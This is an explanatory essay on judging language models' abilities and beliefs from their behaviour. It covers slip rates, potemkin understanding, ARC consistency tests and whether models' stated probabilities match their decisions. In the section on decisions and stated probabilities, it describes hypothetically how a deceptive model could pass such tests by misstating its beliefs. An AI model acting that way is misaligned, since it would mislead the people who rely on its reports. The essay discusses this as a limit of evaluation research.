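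| Slip rate | Probability of knowledge after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

An examiner can make right answers more informative by removing the multiple-choice options. If the model has to name the disease without them, the guess rate might fall to 0.01, and with a slip rate of 0.1 a right answer would raise the probability of knowledge to 0.99. The examiner has no equally simple way to make wrong answers more informative, because the slip rate depends on how the system works and the examiner may not know what causes it to slip.

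An overall score doesn't reveal the slip rate either. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers, its expected accuracy is k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g, where s is the slip rate and g is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, a model scores 57.5 per cent if it knows 50 per cent of the answers and slips on 10 per cent of them, or if it knows 70 per cent and slips on about 29 per cent of them.

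Asking about each fact twice, in different words, can help distinguish the two models. If guesses and slips happen independently each time, the model that knows half the facts gets both versions right about 44 per cent of the time, and the model that knows 70 per cent does so only about 38 per cent of the time. But slips may not be independent. Suppose a model knows 70 facts out of 100, but for 20 of those 70, something about the subject always makes it answer as if it were guessing. Its scores will look like those of a model that knows 50 facts, however often we ask. This is the identification problem again, except that the unknown factor is an obstacle rather than a goal.

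### Tests made for people

The guess rate accounts for lucky guesses, but a system can also pass a test by having a wrong idea that happens to give the right answers. Examiners ask people only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet conclude that those who pass understand it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conclusion is justified because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

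In the formal version, X is the set of all strings that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. Anyone with a human misconception of the concept will therefore misjudge at least one string in a keystone.

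Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If it is the same as the human set, F_h, keystones test models as well as they test people. But a model might have an interpretation that agrees with the correct one, f*, on the whole keystone and goes wrong elsewhere. It would then pass the test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built.

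They conclude that a test made for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. Their definitions don't quite require this. A model with a bizarre idea of haikus may still fail the test, in which case the test works as intended. The test misses an inhuman misunderstanding only when it leads to the right answer on every question, as might the idea that haikus follow the 5-7-5 pattern except when they are about the sea. However, examiners didn't choose their questions to expose such ideas, so we have no particular reason to expect the questions to do so.

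Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such misunderstandings in seven real models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first had to define a concept, and a correct definition counted as passing the keystone. It then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when the researchers asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

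The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed on 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also got about 28 per cent of their judgements about examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing.

A model might have a consistent but slightly mistaken idea of a concept, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to classify what they had produced. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about a third of the time. Those of o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, conflicted less than 2 per cent of the time. So at least some models had no single interpretation f that explained their mistakes,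 although the formal argument assumes that each model has one. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a wrong answer after a right definition may be a slip rather than a sign of a strange but stable misunderstanding.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands either. It also objects that the study had no human comparison group and that doubling the error rates makes the results look worse. The post overstates the effect of the doubling, because it halves all three rates when the researchers had doubled only one. But the lack of a comparison group is a serious gap. Mancoridis and colleagues assert, with examples, that people who understood a concept wouldn't make these mistakes, but they didn't measure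 how often people do.

Some evidence suggests that people are less consistent than the argument requires. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment with everyday problems about cause and effect, in which changing one word changed the right answer. People and models both did well on some versions and badly on others that seemed to depend on the same understanding, and they tended to fail in similar places. The problems didn't test definitions, so the results don't directly answer Mancoridis and colleagues, but they make it less plausible that human understanding is all or nothing.

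Newer models show a similar gap between different uses of an idea. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, worked with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five other tests of the same rule:

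- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether five new pairs obey it;
- invent a pair that obeys it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

Researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public puzzles. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the standard way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. The extra tests also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score, yet it passed all five extra tests on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax M2.5.

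Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of five tests will pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts, because they tended to fail several tests on the same hard puzzles. Chance also plays a large part. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs.

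Beger and colleagues checked how much the variety of tests mattered, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. Giving each test once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and giving a typical single test five times exposed one in 20.2 per cent. Repeating one kind of question would therefore have exposed most of the failures that the varied tests found. For these puzzles at least, slips seem to explain more of the failures than any split between kinds of understanding.

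They also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for a puzzle but got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time. A wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a right program, so this figure is less informative than it looks. Still, these cases show that a model can be competent enough to write a working program for a rule and yet misjudge whether a particular pair obeys it.

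No model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent of the 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it in the standard way, but they did no formal study of people. So we don't know how many people who solve an ARC puzzle could also pass the other five tests.

### Failing despite competence

A model that has an ability should succeed at tasks that require only that ability, so a failure is some reason to doubt that the model has it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning, provided that nothing else explains the failure equally well. In a well-known example, models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters. In that case, its mistake is more like failing to see the letters clearly than being unable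 to count.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a model can fail at something it has the competence to do. One is that the test makes demands unrelated to the ability being tested. They cite Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill. A system can lack that skill and still follow the grammar, as many young children do.

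Tests can also make different demands on people and models. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it has to answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can solve some problems only by writing out intermediate steps. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) gave 400 ARC puzzles to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. With the same weights, it got 25 per cent right at low effort, 51 per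 cent at medium effort and 72 per cent at high effort.

We can turn these results into a slip rate. Suppose the model is competent at the 72 per cent of puzzles it solves at high effort. Even if all its low-effort successes were among those puzzles, it solved only about 35 per cent of them at low effort, a slip rate of about 65 per cent. This is close to the 0.6 in the table above, where a wrong answer hardly counted against knowledge. But the competence here is an ability to work answers out. Someone who can multiply 347 by 26 on paper knows how to multiply, but didn't know the product before they started. A failure at low effort may therefore be good evidence that the model didn't already have the answer, but poor evidence that it couldn't find it.

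Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining cause mechanistic interference, which happens when one process inside a model disrupts another. Their example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised the answers to the sums in its training data. It later developed a method that worked for any sum, but the memorised answers kept interfering with its results on new sums until further training removed them. Until then, the network contained a correct method but still gave wrong answers, and the researchers could discover this only by looking inside it.

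Too much knowledge can also produce a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to accept or reject definitions, some with small but important errors. In one example, the definition of a standby component that takes over after a failure was missing the words "in a primary element", which left unclear what had to fail. Models that reasoned at length sometimes accepted definitions that simpler models rejected, apparently because they filled in the missing part from what they already knew. A human proofreader who knows a subject well makes the same kind of mistake. In other cases, a model mentioned the problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

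All these explanations are risky because people can use them to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as people on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly.

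Both sides agree that the models failed, but they disagree about whether counting is part of the ability. People also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, though this seems to give them less trouble. Webb and colleagues' explanation is at least testable. If it is right, a model should do much better when it can run a program to do the counting. When removing a proposed obstacle removes the failure, there is good reason to take the explanation seriously. A little further training also sometimes brings out an ability that no change of prompt does, but researchers then have to show that the training didn't teach it.

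### What a model could do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, include this allowance for obstacles in their definition of a capability. Roughly, a model is capable of a task if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given correct answer, but it isn't capable of arithmetic or anything else worth testing. How reliable a model has to be depends on the capability. An evaluator worried about hate speech, for example, may care if a model produces it even once.

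The word "tried" is harder to justify. A simpler definition without it could be that a model has a capability if some way of prompting it makes it reliably succeed. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most people in machine learning think of capabilities this way. But suppose we tell a model to output 57 whatever we ask, and then ask it for 23 + 34. It will correctly answer 57, but only because it is following the instruction, so the answer isn't evidence that it can add.

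The problem gets worse if the evaluator can choose a different prompt for each question. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any procedure for turning a question into an input. In one such procedure, the evaluator tells the kidney model to say "Yes" about every ill patient and "No" about every healthy one. The model would then diagnose everyone correctly, but all the medical knowledge would be in the evaluator's choice of prompts.

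We can exclude these cases by requiring that the model be trying to add or to diagnose. But this seems to introduce the circularity again, because when someone can do something, the obvious sign that they are trying to do it is that they succeed.

Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks and want their account to apply to systems that aren't agents, so they can't just mean that the model wants to succeed. Whatever "trying" consists of, the evaluator needs some sign of it other than success at the task in question, or no failure could ever count against a capability. For example, the kidney model might reliably follow the same instructions when the question is about liver disease. Someone who says it wasn't trying in the kidney cases then has to explain why it would treat kidneys differently. There might be such an explanation, so the identification problem remains, but the failures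 are now some evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The "57" case is easier, because we don't need to know what the model is trying to do. We can change the sum to 23 + 35 and see whether the answer changes. Coincidental successes usually stop when the questions vary enough, so success across varied questions is better evidence than any single success.

### Working backwards from mistakes

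Counting right and wrong answers doesn't record which wrong answers the system gave. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed how much wrong answers can reveal about children learning arithmetic. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45. The correct answer is 35, but taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column gives 45, because 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. If the pupil is following that rule, they will say that 83 − 46 is 43.

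Other faulty rules can give the same answer. A pupil who borrows correctly in the units column but forgets to reduce the tens will also get 45, because 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. That pupil will get 47 for 83 − 46, where the correct answer is 37, so the second question distinguishes all three methods. A question like 58 − 13 can't do this because it needs no borrowing, and all three methods give 45.

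A good diagnosis therefore shows what the pupil knows as well as what they don't. Someone who always takes the smaller digit from the larger can subtract single digits and knows to work in columns, but doesn't know how to borrow. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless mistakes wouldn't follow the rule from question to question. But the diagnosis doesn't show why the pupil follows the rule, since an actor playing a confused child could give the same answers.

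Brown and Burton worked in an area where researchers could list the likely faulty rules by hand. ARC puzzles have far too many to list, and in November 2026 LeGris and colleagues reported a way to search for them automatically. They began with a correct program for each puzzle. They gave a language model that program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

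After leaving out near misses, blank grids and copies of the grids on display, they reproduced 49 per cent of 7,402 wrong answers from people. For models, the share ranged from 51.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 62.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b at low effort. So about half of the people's mistakes, and somewhat more of the models', look like a wrong rule applied correctly.

Many of the rules are understandable mistakes. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. The programs for wrong answers were also simpler than the correct ones. Editing tends to shorten programs anyway, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and the programs for wrong answers were still shorter.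 For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was greater at lower effort.

About 1.7 per cent of the human mistakes that the method reproduced matched programs that fit every demonstration but gave a different answer from the official rule on the test grid. These people may have done nothing wrong, because the rule they found explained everything they had seen, even though the puzzle's designer intended a different one. A wrong answer on a test like this may show only that the solver didn't find the intended rule.

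The method has an important weakness compared with Brown and Burton's, because it finds a program after seeing the mistake and usually doesn't check whether the program predicts what the same person will do next. Half of the human mistakes it reproduced fitted at least two different programs. LeGris and colleagues also tested it on 148 mistakes they had created by altering correct programs, so they knew the faulty rule behind each one. The method found a matching program for almost all of them when it could change enough lines, but it found the exact one only about two-thirds of the time. A matching program is therefore a plausible guess about the rule, and the person's answer to a second puzzle, on which the candidate programs give different answers, would be much better evidence.

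These results also bear on whether models misunderstand things in the ways people do, which the argument about potemkins depends on. People and models most often went wrong by basing part of the rule on the wrong feature, as in the puzzle about the red shape. But the two groups found different puzzles difficult. Their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, whereas those of the different models and effort settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A test whose questions expose people's mistakes can therefore miss many of the models' mistakes, even if the mistakes are of similar kinds.

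### Advice to ignore behaviour

Some critics think all of this is too trusting, because people readily see minds in things that lack them. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, treated it as a therapist. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines what he calls the overattribution heuristic, the advice that often follows from this worry. It holds that behaviour is no evidence of a general cognitive ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. Rushing finds this heuristic in the work of Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for example. They argue that language models can't understand language because they lack grounding, a connection between words and the things in the world they refer to.

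If failing a test would lower our confidence that a system has an ability, passing it has to raise our confidence. This is because our confidence before the test has to equal the average of our confidence after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely each is. In the four-option example, 0.575 × 0.78 + 0.425 × 0.12 gives the original 0.5, apart from rounding. A version of the advice in which failure always lowers our confidence but success never raises it is therefore inconsistent with probability theory.

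Rushing makes the heuristic more precise and finds that it makes failing a test evidence that the system has the special theoretical feature, which is absurd. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the feature is grounding and that a system without it can't understand language. A grounded system has a 90 per cent chance of understanding language if it passes our test and a 30 per cent chance if it fails. We don't know whether our system is grounded. According to the heuristic, its result alone shouldn't change the probability that it understands, which we set at 18 per cent. The probability that it is grounded must then be 20 per cent if it passes (0.18 / 0.9) and 60 per cent if it fails (0.18 / 0.3).

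For that to be true, the probability that the system is grounded must be 20 per cent if it passes (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) and 60 per cent if it fails (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). A system that fails a language test would then be three times as likely to be grounded as one that passes, which contradicts the view that grounding helps a system use language.

Rushing also considers a weaker heuristic, on which success is only very slight evidence of ability. In the example above, failure still favours grounding even if success counts for very little. The way to avoid this result is to suppose that nearly every system would pass the test, because a pass would then be expected and so would be only slight evidence. But the critics think that real ability is rare and that sophisticated behaviour is one of its marks, so they can't easily say that such behaviour is common.

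A critic who is certain that a system lacks grounding, and that understanding requires grounding, can still consistently ignore everything the system does. Rushing's argument applies to critics who are not certain. He recommends that they drop the heuristic and let behaviour count against their theories too, becoming less confident that a feature is essential if systems without it keep passing well-designed tests.

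## Do a model's decisions match the beliefs it states?

If a model's choices alone can't settle what it believes, we can ask it and check whether its choices fit the answer. Smolin and Wilder asked models to state a probability as a number between 0 and 1, as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as the range that contained it. They also offered bets. A model that accepts a bet to win two points if the patient has kidney disease and lose one otherwise is acting as though the chance of disease is above a third.

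Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities don't need to ask it for a number. Suppose we ask whether a patient is ill, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the next token and "No" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other words. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, would divide 0.6 by 0.8, the total for the two answers, and call the result, 0.75, the model's belief in "Yes". They use "belief" only as a label and take no position on whether models have beliefs. They prove that if tokens are picked in proportion to their probabilities, the average of this number over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model chooses "Yes". The number therefore measures a tendency to choose, which isn't the same as a degree of belief. A model that is 70 per cent sure the patient is ill should answer "Yes" every time if its goal is to be right,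 so its token probability for "Yes" should be close to 1.

The confidence a model states can also differ from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared them in two early OpenAI models. On questions about less common facts, the probability-based confidence fell very low, while stated confidence remained too high.

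With people, economists encourage careful answers by paying for accuracy. A common method fines a forecaster the square of the error, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. A forecaster whose real belief is p expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. If she thinks the chance of disease is 0.3, stating 0.3 costs her 0.21 on average, and stating 0.1 or 0.5 costs her 0.25. Not every fine has this property. If it were simply the distance between q and the outcome, she would do best to state 0.

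All this assumes that she wants the money, and a language model can't easily be paid. Yamin and colleagues announced the squared-error rule to models anyway. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the announcement changed the stated probabilities by about as much as repeating the question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers moved by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 on repetition. Stable answers are hard to interpret, because they could come from a model that was already stating its real belief or from one that ignored scores.

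Models have one advantage over people as subjects. Stating a probability can influence what a person does next, but researchers can ask a model for its probability and its decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other.

### When a decision reveals more than the statement

Yamin and colleagues used this separation to test whether a stated probability reflects all the information the model has. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, those 40 would be no more likely to have the disease than the other 60, so about 12 of them would have it. But if 18 of the 40 have it, and only 12 of the other 60, the diagnoses drew on information that the stated probability left out.

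The argument relies on the near-rational agent introduced earlier. Formally, such an agent sets the probability λ(a) of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ λ(a) × [Σ p(s)u(a, s)] − C(λ),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over states of the world. The part in square brackets is the expected utility of an action, and C is a penalty that allows for departures from simply maximising it. The patient's file affects the choice only through the belief p(s). If the agent has the same belief about two patients, it therefore has the same chance of diagnosing each, and which of them it actually diagnoses is a matter of luck that can't depend on who is ill. In technical terms, the action is independent of the true state, given the belief.

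This holds whatever the agent's utilities are, as long as they don't depend directly on the file. It also holds for agents that distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, as people seem to.

A model can pass the test even if its stated probabilities are inaccurate. If 50 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would be badly calibrated, but its stated probability could still contain all the information its decisions used. A model can also fail without hiding anything. If its statements vary at random around a steady belief, its decision adds information because it is a second measurement of that belief. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points, so this kind of noise may explain some of the extra information in the decisions.

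### Decisions should follow the stated probability

A model could pass the independence test by choosing both its probability and its diagnosis at random, because the diagnosis would then carry no information about the patient. So Yamin and colleagues also require decisions to shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With two options, this means diagnosing disease more often. But their models could also decline to decide, and it isn't obvious whether a model should decline more or less often as the probability rises.

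The test gives each action a number, d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), which is how much more the action is worth to the model if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. If the model's choices match its stated beliefs, the average of d(a) over those choices must not fall as the stated probability rises. Nobody knows the model's utilities, but a computer can search for values of d(a) that satisfy this condition.

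For example, suppose d is 0 for a diagnosis of "healthy" and 1 for "ill", with its value for declining left open. With low-risk patients, the model declines half the time and otherwise says "healthy". With higher-risk patients, it says "ill" 40 per cent of the time and "healthy" 60 per cent of the time, and never declines. The average of d goes from half its value for declining to 0.4, so it rises only if that value is below 0.8. A near-rational agent with the stated beliefs could have such a value. With more groups of patients, there may be no value that works, and then the model's choices can't come from such an agent.

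Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions both hold if and only if there is a near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities and would produce exactly the same pattern of statements, decisions and outcomes. A researcher who has only these data therefore can't test the stated beliefs any further without assuming more about the model's preferences.

A dishonest model can therefore pass this test, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model always states half its real belief and diagnoses disease whenever that belief is above 0.5. Its statements distinguish patients as finely as its beliefs do, so its decisions add no further information, and it diagnoses disease more often as the stated probability rises. An honest agent that diagnosed disease whenever its belief was above 0.25 would look identical. A more thoroughly deceptive model could privately recognise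 the disease but state a probability of 5 per cent and act on that figure.

### Results on four medical tasks

They ran the tests on four tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying babies, used artificial cases from networks that an expert in children's medicine had built. For each task, they gave every model 200 patient descriptions, five times each. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5, which they counted as two models because they ran it with both minimal and high reasoning.

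All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict who was ill from the stated probability alone. They then added the decision and measured how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
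| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were uncertain enough that there may have been no improvement. The average fall also differed greatly between tasks, at 16.3 per cent for heart disease and 2.1 per cent for fever. The fall was 0.00 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, even though the independence test had detected a violation there too, so a detectable gap can be too small to matter. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the true frequencies of disease didn't remove the violations.

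The models did better on the other condition. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the choices shifted clearly in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the data fitted a weaker version of the condition, in which the choices never shifted the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the weaker version too. On these tasks, a stated probability was an incomplete but useful guide to what the stronger models would do.

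### One number behind sixteen answers

Yamin and colleagues take the stated probability as the belief and ask whether it could be right. Smolin and Wilder, the second of whom also worked on the earlier study, treat it as one noisy reading of a latent belief, an unobserved number z between 0 and 1 that they infer from many answers about the same case. Their cases came from kidney screening, the game Werewolf and social science. In the Werewolf cases, the model read the record of a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it predicted which of two groups in a survey experiment would have the higher average.

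Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for the probability as a number, a rating or a range, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the 13 covered four decisions, each presented in three equivalent ways. For instance, one prompt might tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent, another might state that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. An agent that maximises expected points should say yes to all three once the probability reaches 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent.

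A single number could encode any behaviour at all if the rules connecting it to the answers were complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder kept the rules simple. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, sees no way to avoid setting some standard for how beliefs and actions should fit together. For a yes-or-no decision j, the rule was

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds and β_j is positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, so this gives its threshold. The larger β_j is, the more sharply its answers change there. If β_j is 2 and the threshold is 0.2, the model recommends screening about 17 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when it is 0.2, and 80 per cent of the time when it is a third.

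For a stated probability, the rule was a Beta distribution,

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ),

which has an average of z and less spread the larger φ is. Ratings and ranges had a rule similar to the one for decisions.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β, φ and the overall spread of z from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. The scores of 80 to 95 per cent mentioned earlier for highly capable models come from this test. They measure concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers.

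All the prompts about a patient refer to the same file, so some agreement between the answers is unsurprising. A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of prompt that the fitted rules have never covered. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one shared formula,

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the instruction implies. They fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers to the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictions rank a random "yes" above a random "no", stayed close to 1. That is difficult to explain if each answer is an isolated piece of text with no connection to the others. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

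The researchers also tried allowing a second hidden number for each case, which could affect decisions without changing the average stated probability. It could represent, for example, a reluctance to worry frightened patients. Adding this number hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions, which is some evidence that the models weren't applying different preferences to different files. However, the kidney files listed things like age, body mass and salt intake, and contained little information about which patients might be frightened.

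### How good is a single stated probability?

Smolin and Wilder tested how much predictive performance they lost by asking a model only for a probability, instead of asking 16 questions about every patient. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that they got from all the other answers. For weak models, it gave considerably less.

This is compatible with the finding that stated probabilities failed the independence test in all 16 of Yamin and colleagues' combinations, because a statement can capture most of what is behind a decision and still leave out enough for a statistical test to detect. Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the independence test using the belief they had inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the truth beyond that belief, with an average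 relative violation below 5 per cent. The inferred belief had an advantage in this test, because the decision being tested was one of the 16 answers used to infer it.

None of this shows that the stated probabilities are honest. The Beta formula assumes that the stated probability equals the belief on average. If a model always stated half of what it believed, the inferred beliefs and thresholds would be half the real ones, and the predictions could be nearly as good. Only the thresholds might look odd, because the prompts specify them, and a model that followed the instruction to screen at 20 per cent would appear to be screening at 10.

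Smolin and Wilder compared Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, acted at thresholds close to those in its instructions, however they presented the decision. The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept the same decision described as screening. If such a model states a 60 per cent chance of disease and then turns down a two-to-one bet on it, it looks as if the model doesn't believe its stated probability.

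Smolin and Wilder's explanation is that the weaker models have degrees of belief that don't take the form of probabilities. These models tend to rank patients' risk consistently, but make mistakes when they convert the ranking into a number or apply a numerical rule. Turning down bets could also be risk aversion, which Smolin and Wilder don't count as irrational. Either way, when a weak model gives a patient a 60 per cent chance of disease, that is better evidence that it ranks the patient above one given a lower figure than that it thinks disease is more likely than not.

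### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning

Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning differs from one run to the next. It is therefore unclear whether a belief belongs to the weights, which are the same in every conversation, to a particular conversation, or to a character the model adopts in it.

Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without giving a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. The piece of reasoning that preceded an answer typically explained about half the variation in the answers about a case. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would be no more alike than answers that followed different pieces.

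A second experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and all 16 prompts. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's decisions from its probability judgements, and vice versa, even when the two came after different pieces of reasoning. The predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both came after the same piece. So these models seem to start each conversation with a rough belief and revise it as they reason.

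This matters for any test that asks for a belief in one conversation and a decision in another. Separating the questions prevents the first answer from influencing the second, but it also allows the model to reason to a different belief in each conversation. A tester may then mistake the mismatch for a failure to act on a belief, even though each answer matched the belief the model reached in that conversation. The alternative is to ask both questions after the same reasoning, as in the second experiment.

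### Bets against stated beliefs

Earlier work found a much weaker match between models' stated beliefs and their decisions. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some small open-weight ones. They used 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They first got the model's probability, either by asking for a number or by measuring its token probabilities for "T" and "F". Then they showed it a market price and asked it to bet.

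A model that puts the chance at 60 per cent when the market price implies 45 should bet on "Yes". In every setting, each model bet on the side its belief favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and strong models such as GPT-4o bet on the other side more than half the time. When the goal called for cautious bets, most models would have come closer to the ideal bets for their own beliefs by never betting. The stronger models were able to work out a correct bet, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount when given a fair coin and a market that put heads at 25 or 75 per cent.

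Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment's design, because the models saw the market price only when they bet, and a sensible forecaster might adjust its estimate towards that price. This could explain bets of the wrong size, but not bets on the wrong side. A model that moves from 60 per cent part of the way towards a market price of 45 per cent still has an estimate above the price, so it should still bet "Yes". Random differences in reasoning don't fully explain the mismatch either, because a model's choice of side was fairly stable between two versions of the betting task, with a correlation of about 85 to 90 per cent.

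Another possibility is that the example in Pal and colleagues' betting prompt might pull a model towards "Yes" on every question, whatever probability it stated before. The prompt instructs the model to form its own estimate, then illustrates the calculation with an estimate ten points above the market price, which makes "Yes" the right bet. An experiment could test for this effect by using an example that favours "No" for half the questions.

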